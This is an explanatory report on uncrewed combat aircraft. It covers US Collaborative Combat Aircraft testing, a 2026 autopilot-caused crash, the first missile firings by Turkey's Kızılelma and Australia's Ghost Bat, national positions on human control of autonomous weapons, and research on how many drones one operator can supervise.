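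### Test flights and a crash

By February 2026, Collins and Shield AI had begun semi-autonomous flight tests using the reference architecture, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force CCA Mission Autonomy Phase Begins With Software From Collins Aerospace*. Collins's software, Sidekick, flew on the General Atomics prototype that month. In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026), the U.S. Air Force presented the architecture's use on several companies' aircraft as proof that it could "break vendor lock".

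These flights showed that one company's mission software could direct another company's aircraft. A harder test is to replace the mission software on a working aircraft and repeat the same mission. A swap that takes engineers a week would still be useful, but one that takes a year and requires changes to the flight software would leave the Air Force largely locked in to its existing vendors.

The manufacturers run the early test flights, Edwards Air Force Base in California carries out independent evaluations, and an Experimental Operations Unit from Nellis in Nevada tries the aircraft as a combat squadron would, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*. In spring 2026 members of that unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards, the first time operators had controlled a CCA prototype independently of engineers and test pilots, according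 to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. They also practised deploying the aircraft and keeping it running, which matters if small teams are to operate it from scattered airfields.

According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt.

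An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to fly safely. A heavier aircraft must fly faster to produce enough lift, so if the software's weight figure is 10 per cent too low, it may try to climb at an airspeed about 5 per cent too low. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls. If it is further back than the software is set for, a command for a gentle climb can raise the nose too far and stall the wing, with little height in which to recover if this happens soon after take-off.

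General Atomics' president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot the company had developed for the CCA. The failure was therefore in flight autonomy and is little evidence about the competing mission programs. The YFQ-42 flew again on 20 May after a joint review with the Air Force, according to Defense One (2026).

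The aircraft's weight also changes during a mission. An AIM-120 air-to-air missile weighs about 350 pounds, and the autopilot has to adjust as soon as the aircraft fires one. The Air Force began its weapons tests with inert missiles that stayed attached to the aircraft. The YFQ-44A then fired an AIM-120 from under its wing in July, and the YFQ-42A fired one from its internal bay in November. Firing from a bay is more complicated because the doors must open and the missile must drop clear of the aircraft, but carrying weapons inside makes the drone harder to detect by radar.

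Both missiles flew towards digital targets, which exist only as data. The firings showed that each aircraft could release a missile safely and that the chain of commands worked. They could not show whether the drone would find a real opponent with its own sensors, or whether the missile would hit one that turned away. One announced shot from each type also gives almost no evidence of how often a launch might fail.

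In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.

The Air Force has also been testing how to control the drones away from large bases. In August five companies brought portable control stations to the 178th Wing in Ohio, which already flies Reapers remotely, according to the U.S. Air Force. Moving a drone quickly to a new airfield is less useful if its control equipment takes much longer to arrive.

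In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech in Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the distance at roughly 1,785 miles (1,550 nautical miles). The prototypes cannot refuel in flight. If they made the trip without landing, they flew slightly farther than a 700-mile mission out and back, though they used no fuel for combat.

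The flight does not show that CCAs can use civil airspace freely. Trevithick and Altman thought crewed aircraft had surely accompanied the aircraft on this flight and the Air Force must have obtained special clearances. The Protector's certificate is meant to reduce the need for such escorts and clearances.

At Emerald Flag, the drones were due to join older and newer crewed fighters on an offensive mission. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit said in September that it would be the first live test of the whole chain from command to action. He wanted to know whether the radio worked and whether the button that designates a target did what the pilot expected. These are basic questions for an aircraft already in production. Even if both work, that won't show how many drones a busy pilot can manage. The Air Force has said it will release only limited details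 afterwards.

### Ordering before the software is ready

Concurrency is the Pentagon's term for producing a weapon while still developing or testing it. This saves time if the design is nearly right, but if testing reveals a serious fault, the government has to repair every aircraft it has already bought.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, has warned for decades against buying aircraft before testing them. In 2006 one of its directors told lawmakers that the Pentagon should "fly before they buy" the F-35, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The F-35 is now an uncomfortable parallel for the CCA, because its manufacturer began building jets with new computer hardware, called TR-3, before the software for it worked properly. The US services agreed to accept the jets with reduced software that disabled some combat functions. By the end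 of September 2025 they had received 158, none of them ready for combat, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. That was nearly a fifth of all the F-35s they had received.

The CCA programme could end up in the same position, with finished aircraft waiting for their software. Buying the software separately gives the Air Force another supplier to turn to if one company falls behind, an option it lacked on the F-35, but it won't help if all three programs are late because the task is harder than expected.

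GAO has more recent evidence that the Pentagon tends to underestimate such tasks. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (GAO, 2026) reports that 18 of 40 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. It recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. The assessment does not separately review the CCA, so this warning comes from other programmes. The CCA partly follows the advice, because its mission autonomy software has its own contracts and schedule, but the Air Force still needs both the aircraft and the software before it can use the CCA as planned.

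Some critics wanted the programme to move more slowly from the start. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Trouble on the Horizon* (2024) urged lawmakers to pause funding for the new generation of fighter programmes until the services had studied the alternatives. It also recommended that companies finish at least 90 percent of a design before its critical review, the main check before building begins. That rule would have reduced the risk of expensive changes, but it suits software poorly because developers are expected to keep improving the software for as long as the aircraft flies.

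Helfrich has defended the faster approach, saying the response to the April crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. In other words, the Air Force would rather lose money or a prototype during testing than leave pilots to fight without the drones. The crash partly supports him, because engineers found and fixed the fault in about six weeks and nobody was hurt. If the prototype had been crewed, a pilot might have died and the pause would probably have been much longer.

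But the crash is also a good argument for testing before buying. The fault appeared ten weeks before the production award, when there were only a few prototypes to ground and correct. If it had been discovered in 2029, it could have grounded every FQ-42 during a crisis. A fault in mission autonomy may also be less obvious than a crash. If a drone sometimes turned its radar on too early, it could reveal a formation's position and endanger the pilots flying with it, so the Air Force would not have avoided operational risk.

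The cost of concurrency depends on whether the fault is in the software or the hardware. Engineers can copy a tested software fix to every aircraft cheaply, but a hardware fault is much more expensive to fix. For example, if the winning mission program needed a more powerful computer and replacing the old one cost $1 million per aircraft, the total would be $40 million for a first lot of 40, $150 million for 150 aircraft and $500 million for 500. Operational tests might also show that the sensors are in the wrong place or the data link is too slow for several drones, and either could cost far more to fix.

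A small first lot therefore seems sensible. The Air Force needs aircraft to train with, manufacturers need practice building them, and crews can't properly test a group of drones with only a few prototypes. Even without finished mission autonomy, a pilot could presumably send a CCA along a simple route as an extra missile carrier. The case for building 150 or more a year is much weaker until one mission program has flown realistic missions on both types, against jamming and uncooperative opponents.

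The Congressional Research Service suggested in November 2025 that lawmakers might examine whether the Air Force had planned adequately for testing, manufacturing and using large numbers of CCAs. They would need the size of each production lot to judge how much money is at risk before the software is ready, but the Air Force has not published those numbers.

Congress will also probably receive the fiscal 2028 budget request before the Air Force makes its final software choice in summer 2027, so lawmakers may have to decide on a larger order without knowing the result. An earlier decision is due when the six-month software contracts expire. If they began when the Air Force announced them, that will be in mid-December 2026, at about the same time as Emerald Flag.

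## Ghost Bat and Kızılelma: missile firings from uncrewed fighters

Uncrewed jets from Turkey and Australia shot down real targets in late 2025, before the American CCA prototypes fired their first missiles at simulated targets in 2026. On 29 November 2025, a Bayraktar Kızılelma, built by the Turkish company Baykar, destroyed a jet-powered target drone off the Black Sea coast. Nine days later, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing designed and builds in Australia, destroyed another at the Woomera range in South Australia. The Kızılelma found its target with its own radar, while the Ghost Bat depended on a crewed fighter. Boeing disclosed where the permission to fire came from, but Baykar did not.

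### Kızılelma over the Black Sea

Baykar had practised the shot against a crewed aircraft ten days earlier. The drone locked on to one of two Turkish F-16s taking part and fired a simulated missile, according to Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025). Its Murad radar had detected the F-16 at 48 kilometres, Daily Sabah reported. If the two aircraft were closing at 500 metres a second, they would have met 96 seconds later, so a person would have had time to approve a shot.

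In the live test described in Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), five F-16s from Merzifon air base joined the Kızılelma over Sinop, with the commander of the Turkish air force in one of the cockpits. The test team launched a fast target drone, which the Kızılelma detected and tracked with its radar. The Kızılelma then fired a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile for targets beyond visual range, from under its wing and hit the target. Janes identified the aircraft as the fifth prototype. The Aviationist (2025) reports that one F-16 and an Akıncı, a Turkish propeller drone, flew alongside as safety aircraft.

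The War Zone's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* pointed out that one statement about the test left unclear whether the drone had acquired the target with its radar or its Toygun camera system. In its longer account, Baykar names the radar.

Baykar did not disclose who authorised the launch or where that person was. Turkish Minute (2025) reported the company's claim that the drone had used the missile "independently" against a target outside its operator's line of sight. Baykar emphasised the drone's own radar, so "independently" more likely meant that no other aircraft supplied the target's position, though it could also mean that nobody approved the shot. The company also left out the firing range, whether the target manoeuvred, and how much of the approach the software flew by itself.

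A Reaper hit an aerial target with a short-range AIM-9 missile in 2017, according to Militarnyi's *Kizilelma UAV Becomes First to Successfully Use Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile*. Baykar therefore exaggerated when it called the Kızılelma the first and only uncrewed aircraft to show that it could fight in the air. Its narrower claim, that the Kızılelma was the first uncrewed aircraft to hit a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile, is more defensible.

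### Ghost Bat at Woomera

Boeing (2025) published more about how people and machines divided the work. An F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter, a crewed E-7A Wedgetail radar plane and the Ghost Bat took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator on the E-7A took charge of the drone and oversaw its safety and the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the drone and identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the targeting data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120 missile, which destroyed the target.

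| Step | Kızılelma, 29 November 2025 | Ghost Bat, 8 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking the target | The drone's own radar | A crewed Super Hornet |
| Passing on the track | No transfer between aircraft reported | Shared among three aircraft |
| Moving into position | Not disclosed | The drone adjusted its own position |
| Authorising the launch | Not disclosed | The E-7A, in the air |
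| Result | Target hit | Target destroyed |

Boeing did not explain what the authorisation involved. The operator may have checked the target on the E-7A's own radar or simply approved the track that the Super Hornet supplied. If the operator only approved the track, a mistake by the Super Hornet's crew would have appeared on all three aircraft, and the approval would have added little protection. A long-range missile usually needs updates on the target's position until its own radar can take over. Boeing did not disclose which aircraft sent these updates, or whether the operator could have called off the attack after launch.

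The test took nine months to go from idea to shot, according to a wing commander quoted by the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Boeing said developing and integrating the equipment took under eight months. The Ghost Bat sits lower than a Super Hornet, so the ground crew needed a new way to lift the missile onto it. They also had no pilot in a cockpit to run through the usual checks with.

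In its next weapons test, Boeing moved the authorisation to the ground. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that a Ghost Bat had released a small guided bomb. The drone chose a release position that reduced its exposure to simulated threats, and a Boeing employee at the ground control station then authorised the attack on a target that people had already designated. A company employee can reasonably do this on a test range, but in a war a military operator under a commander's orders would make the decision. The test therefore showed that the approval step worked technically, but not how an air force would use it.

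### Two small fleets

Both aircraft supplement crewed fighters, at least for now. The Australian government wants the Ghost Bat to make its crewed aircraft deadlier and more likely to survive, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). The day after the missile test, the government announced about A$1.4 billion (US$930 million) for the programme, including six operational Block 2 aircraft and a prototype of an improved Block 3.

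The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reported that Australia already had eight Block 1 prototypes and had ordered at least three earlier Block 2s. *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reported that the Royal Australian Air Force is on track to have ten operational aircraft by 2028. Three Block 2s and another six make nine, so either the earlier order was slightly larger or the air force still needs one more.

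The Ghost Bat carried its missile on an external pylon. In June 2026 Boeing announced plans for internal weapon bays and larger wings (D'Urso, 2026, *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat*). Australia is also considering British weapons for the aircraft (Kadidal, *Australia explores European weapons integration for Ghost Bat*). Each change will need its own tests, because the December 2025 firing tested only one missile on one prototype.

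Turkey received its first Kızılelmas sooner. Baykar delivered three on 19 November 2026, after acceptance tests and 600 training and test sorties, according to Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026). Savunma Günlüğü's *KIZILELMA Artık TSK Envanterinde! İlk 3 Uçak Teslim Edildi!* (2026) reported that they came from series production, so they were not converted prototypes. Baykar has not given the total flight hours or number of accidents for the 600 sorties, so the figure is hard to use as evidence of reliability. The delivery announcement also did not give the size of Turkey's order.

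In the year between the missile test and the delivery, two Kızılelmas flew in close formation under software control, and the type fired a supersonic missile and released weapons from its internal bay. Baykar called the Kızılelma the world's first unmanned fighter to enter service, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. But China put the GJ-11, another jet-powered combat drone, into service in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026). Baykar's claim is therefore true only if the GJ-11 doesn't count as a fighter.

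Turkey has a stronger reason than Australia to want its drone to do a crewed fighter's work. After Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, the United States removed it from the F-35 programme in 2019 and imposed sanctions on the Turkish defence procurement agency the next year. Al-Monitor describes the Kızılelma as part of an effort to rely less on foreign suppliers and maintain air deterrence. But three drones carrying up to 1,500 kilograms each can't replace a fleet of F-35s, and Turkey does not appear to have linked them to the retirement of any crewed type.

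### What the two governments mean by human control

Australia set out its position in *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 paper listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. (The GGE is the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Under this approach, people control a weapon through many measures, including its design, testing and legal review, crew training, rules of engagement and targeting orders. Approval at the moment of firing is only one possible measure.

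There is a good argument for this approach. A tired operator with five seconds to approve a shot may have less real influence than the engineers and commanders who decided months earlier where the weapon could be used and against what. But those decisions can't take account of an airliner that strays into the area on the day. The approach therefore works best when somebody can still intervene, or when the area and time are limited enough that surprises are unlikely.

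It can also be hard to tell whether such a system is working. Opinio Juris (2024) argued that debates about military AI generally lack a link between broad principles and measurable performance, and examined Australia's paper as an attempt to provide that link. For example, a test engineer can't tell from the principle "people must remain in control" how often a drone may mistake one aircraft for another.

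Türkiye supports human control in general terms. Its *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges*, sent to the UN in 2025, called for human control, judgment and oversight to remain central to decisions in military systems that use AI. It also suggested registration systems that would let investigators trace how a military AI system reached a decision. In another UN statement that year, Türkiye endorsed "meaningful human control".

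Turkey was more specific in September 2026, when the expert group was about to adopt its final report. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said that references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had authorised beforehand.

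The wider those limits are, the less control a person has. A person might authorise a drone to shoot down one aircraft that a radar operator has identified, or any aircraft that enters a certain area during the next six hours. Both limits are set beforehand, but in the second case the drone makes the most important choice, which is which aircraft to attack. Australia's layered approach could allow the same problem. Boeing's account of the Woomera test describes much tighter control than either government has publicly promised to keep in a war.

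The two countries differ most clearly in their legal duties. Australia has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons, and it has published an outline of how it does so. Turkey is not a party, so the Protocol doesn't oblige it to review the Kızılelma's weapons, though it may still do so. Its delegate told the UN group that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that Turkey did not accept the report's wording as settled customary law. Neither government appears to have published a review of its aircraft, but states usually keep such reviews secret.

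Neither Australia nor Turkey has pushed for an outright ban on autonomous weapons. The Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018) called a ban premature but added that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". Turkey told the CCW group that its work should not lead to a binding treaty. The November 2026 conference that followed ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For now, national policy largely determines how much these drones may do.

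The expert group's draft description, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The chair explained in September 2026 that classification depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The description includes a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, such as enemy fighters, but excludes one that attacks only a particular enemy formation picked out by people. The approval at Woomera therefore doesn't settle how to classify the Ghost Bat, because its software might be able to do more than Boeing let it do that day.

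### What one arranged shot can prove

The firings showed that both aircraft could carry a live missile, release it safely and aim it well enough to hit a fast target. The Kızılelma's radar and missile worked together in the air, and the Ghost Bat could use a target track from another aircraft. The firings went further than the American shots at digital targets because a real missile had to home in on a real aircraft.

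But as with the American firings, one success is weak evidence of reliability. A claim of 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence would require 59 successes in a row. Older tests of the same missile can supply some of this evidence, but they don't cover the new drone, its software or its data links. Companies also have little reason to announce failed attempts.

Another aircraft's track is easier to use when the target flies predictably. Suppose the target flies at 250 metres a second and the shared position is two seconds old. Software can predict its current position almost exactly if it flies straight, but if it begins a 5 g turn, the prediction will be wrong by about 100 metres after two seconds and 600 metres after five. A missile's own radar can correct some of that error, but in a real fight a delayed track may put the drone in the wrong place to shoot.

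The biggest gap in the tests was identification. At Woomera, the Super Hornet identified a target that the organisers had supplied. The Kızılelma had friendly F-16s around it, but Baykar did not indicate that its software had to tell them apart from the target. Suppose a drone's software recognises 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless ones for hostile. It will never attack the wrong aircraft on a range where the target is the only other one, but in a sky with one hostile aircraft and 99 harmless ones, about half of those it labels hostile will be harmless.

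An enemy would try to make this worse, for example by sending out decoys that look like fighters on radar, imitating the signals of friendly aircraft or inserting a false track into the shared data. A target drone launched by the test team doesn't do any of this. Turkey's UN submission lists "tactical deceits" among the challenges of military AI.

Jamming would also affect the two drones differently. The Ghost Bat needed the Super Hornet's track and the E-7A's permission, so jamming either message could have prevented the shot. This dependence would keep a person in control but make the drone much less useful when jammed. The Kızılelma used its own radar and needed no outside track, though an enemy can jam a radar too. If its link to the operator failed, it might hold fire, go home or continue within preset limits, but Baykar has not disclosed which. A drone that can find targets by itself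 is better able to fight through jamming, but commanders are also more tempted to let it fire without asking permission.

Even a harder test could not cover every situation. A working paper for the UN group (GGE on LAWS, 2019) warned that all autonomous weapons will be somewhat unpredictable because of how they interact with their surroundings, and that machine learning makes them more so. It suggested limits on the task, area and duration, and treated supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off as minimum requirements.

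A more informative trial would put several aircraft in front of the drone, some of them off limits, and count how often it correctly held fire. The test team could make one target imitate a friendly aircraft, jam the link just before authorisation, and have the operator cancel an attack at the last moment. Neither Boeing nor Baykar appears to have announced a trial like that.

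## One operator for several aircraft

The Massed Modular Aircraft and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) both depend on one person directing several drones. The US Air Force has been trying to do this since at least 2005. Software now does most of the flying, so the main limit is how many aircraft one person can pay attention to, especially when more than one needs a decision about a weapon.

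### Four Predators and one pilot

In tests over southern Nevada in September 2005, a single pilot controlled two Predators at once and, two days later, four, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base was soon using the multi-aircraft control system on missions over Iraq. Its pilots learned on real missions, had worked up to three aircraft by July 2006 and expected to reach four by the following January.

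Under this system, the pilot could attack with one Predator while the other three watched targets that barely moved. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people instead of eight. The squadron also needed fewer ground control stations, which were in short supply. A general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities* thought sensor operators could handle simple jobs by themselves, such as watching a site, and the pilot could take over for an airstrike.

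In May 2009 the Air Force was still flying each Predator with its own crew. General Schwartz, then chief of staff, called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to Hoffman's *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants”* (2009). The Air Force does not appear to have explained publicly why it had not made it routine for one operator to control four aircraft.

A likely reason is that the work became unmanageable when more than one aircraft needed the pilot's attention. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks and checked it with working pilots. The model scores the pilot's workload at each moment, and a pilot who spends long above 60 may start to perform worse. With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the score stayed below 25 for 91 per cent of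 the time. With four, it was above 60 for 21 per cent of the time, equivalent to about an hour and 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. When the researchers added unexpected events, the score regularly passed 100, partly because the pilot also had to keep communicating with others.

The Air Force tried again with the Reaper on 6 December 2023, when a pilot and a sensor operator at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three of the aircraft for about 30 minutes, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Predator crews had operated several aircraft from a single point of control 18 years earlier, although Walter (2023), in a photograph caption, called the Reaper flight the first attempt to do so.

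The new control station's main advantages over the Predator system are that it can control different types of aircraft and that, in this test, one sensor operator was enough for all three Reapers. But the test crew only moved the aircraft's holding patterns, made a climb and a descent, and operated the sensors. Other crews handled take-off and landing from ordinary stations. The test showed that the equipment worked, but not that two people could run three Reapers through an attack or an emergency. Cannon Air Force Base's *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise* describes the longer-term plan, in which one crew would control whole formations from mobile sites.

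Even if that works, it may reduce staffing by less than it seems to. The general in charge of the project said that sustaining one Reaper orbit took more than 150 people, so three orbits need about 450. With three eight-hour shifts a day, two-person crews for three orbits require 18 people. Using one crew for all three aircraft would reduce that to six. The saving of 12 is less than 3 per cent of the total, though it would be larger after allowing for days off and training.

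### Fighter pilots and a hundred drones

A fighter pilot directing a drone has less attention to spare than a Reaper crew because the pilot is also flying a fighter. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, over Nevada (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). A year later another F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a YFQ-44A, a CCA prototype, which worked out its own manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026).

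Each pilot directed only one drone, while the Air Force has assumed in its planning that each fighter will have two. The formation flight that Stassis reported in November 2026 involved several CCAs, but it tested whether software could coordinate the drones with each other, not whether a busy pilot could supervise them.

General Atomics has mentioned a much larger number for Wildfire, the aircraft it is offering as the Reaper's successor. Its targets include "100 aircraft under semi-autonomous control", Military Times reported, though the company's spokesman presented this as a consideration, not a specification. It is also unclear how many operators would share the 100 aircraft. Ten aircraft per operator would already be ambitious, and controlling all 100 alone would be a completely different job.

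### The fan-out model

Researchers who study ground robots have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle. They call the number fan-out, a term Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use for the number of robots one user can operate at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the situation, decide what to do and give new instructions. The formula is:

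number of aircraft = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each drone can search an area for 180 seconds before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 45 seconds. While the first drone works by itself, the operator has time to attend to 180 ÷ 45 = 4 others, so one operator can handle five drones in total.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting. It may wait because the operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add this waiting time to the interaction time, which reduces the number of aircraft:

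| Average wait | Calculation | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 ÷ 45 + 1 | 5 |
| 15 seconds | 180 ÷ 60 + 1 | 4 |
| 45 seconds | 180 ÷ 90 + 1 | 3 |
| 135 seconds | 180 ÷ 180 + 1 | 2 |

These upper limits are optimistic. Each drone in the example needs 45 seconds of attention every 225 seconds, so an operator with five drones never gets a break. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four drones would keep this operator busy 80 per cent of the time and three would take 60 per cent, so three is a more realistic number than five.

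One person could control 100 aircraft with the same 45-second interactions only if each aircraft could operate by itself for 99 × 45 = 4,455 seconds, or about 74 minutes, between interactions. That is plausible for a drone relaying radio messages over the ocean, but much less so for one hunting mobile missile launchers.

The formula also uses averages, so it leaves out what happens when several aircraft need a decision at once. If all five drones in the example find a possible target at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes, and at 200 knots it flies ten nautical miles in that time. Such coincidences are likely in combat because one hidden radar may threaten a whole group of aircraft when it switches on. Interaction time also varies. Moving a holding pattern may take a few seconds, while checking whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a fuel truck could take minutes.

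In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic. It treats the drones as independent, but an operator might give one order to a whole formation. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, studied a system in which the operator sets goals and software divides the tasks among the vehicles. One person could then direct many more of them, at least while the plan works. The researchers warn that such software can be brittle and unable to respond to unexpected events. The operator would then suddenly have to deal with the vehicles one by one.

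### What the experiments found

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the model on 12 people, mostly military officers or officer cadets. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had flown drones operationally. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two 30-minute sessions. The plan changed seven times in one session and 13 times in the other. Each group of three got a different amount of help from the computer.

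Including the measured waiting times reduced the estimated number of drones a person could handle in the busier session by between 36 and 67 per cent. In the example of five drones, the estimate would fall to between 3.2 and 1.7. Most of the waiting occurred because people failed to notice that a drone needed attention. These lapses averaged more than four minutes, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue.

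More help from the computer was not always better. In one version, it predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The estimate fell least in this version, but still by 36 per cent. With only three people per version, the exact percentages mean little. The lapses of attention are more convincing because they occurred with every kind of help.

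Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor three and then five simulated drones, and found that performance was significantly worse with five. The number of drones one person can monitor depends on the task and the software, so this result doesn't establish four as a general limit.

The most useful evidence on fighter pilots comes from an Air Force simulator study. Nine experienced former military pilots each flew a fighter and commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft, in four battles of up to ten minutes. They could give detailed orders, such as "turn left", or broad ones, such as "attack target". In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) used video of these battles to build a workload model and ran it 1,000 times. On average, 1.58 of the four enemies survived when the pilot had drones, and 3.78 survived when the pilot fought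 alone. The pilot's average workload rose from about 34 to 42 with drones, well below the threshold of 60 that McGrogan and Schneider had used. In a sample run, the workload briefly passed 60 when radio calls arrived during an attack.

Unsurprisingly, four aircraft did better than one. A comparison with three crewed wingmen would have told us more about whether drones are worth the extra work. In the model, giving a drone a broad order scores 6.6, while deciding whether to overrule one scores 11.2. The researchers took these scores from a standard scale and did not measure them, but they make sense, because a pilot who wants to overrule a drone first has to work out what it is doing and why.

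The Air Force Research Laboratory has since had pilots in a simulator oversee four drones on missions against air defences. In *Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions*, Myers (2025) describes two 45-minute missions that each pilot flew, one with drones that started out identical and one with drones that carried different amounts of fuel and weapons. The pilots had to choose which drone to send against each missile site. The fan-out formula ignores this realistic complication, but Myers gave no results.

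Pilots' own impressions may not settle the question either. *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* found that perceived workload fell by similar amounts in two groups, even though their measured performance did not improve equally. An air force that relied only on its pilots' reports of how they were managing could miss a difference in performance.

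### Trusting the computer too much

People who are short of time tend to rely on a computer's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied how inaccurate recommendations affect people who control CCAs. Both work for CAE, which sells military training. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with four drones. On each of four missions, participants had to decide which of five radar signals came from real targets and which from decoys. The computer combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also check the individual readings.

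When the scores were mostly wrong, participants followed them less often but could not fully compensate, and they identified fewer signals correctly. Their trust depended heavily on how a mission began. If the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, trust did not fall significantly. An enemy could exploit this by saving its best decoys until the pilot had come to rely on the system. Participants learned soon after each decision whether they had been right, but in a war that information may come late or never, so misplaced trust could last longer.

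The best-documented wartime case involves the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile.

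A British board of inquiry found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In 2005, the Defense Science Board similarly found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

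Automation bias was only one of the causes. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little else to check the classification against. Even so, having a trained crew decide whether to fire didn't protect the Tornado. A drone operator might have to make the same kind of decision while supervising several other aircraft.

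### Approval at launch or limits set in advance

An Air Force colonel once described the aim as moving people from "in the loop", where a pilot flies one aircraft, to "on the loop", where a pilot oversees a fleet that largely runs itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a person would still make the decisions about airstrikes. However, this division of work doesn't limit how many of those decisions reach the operator at once.

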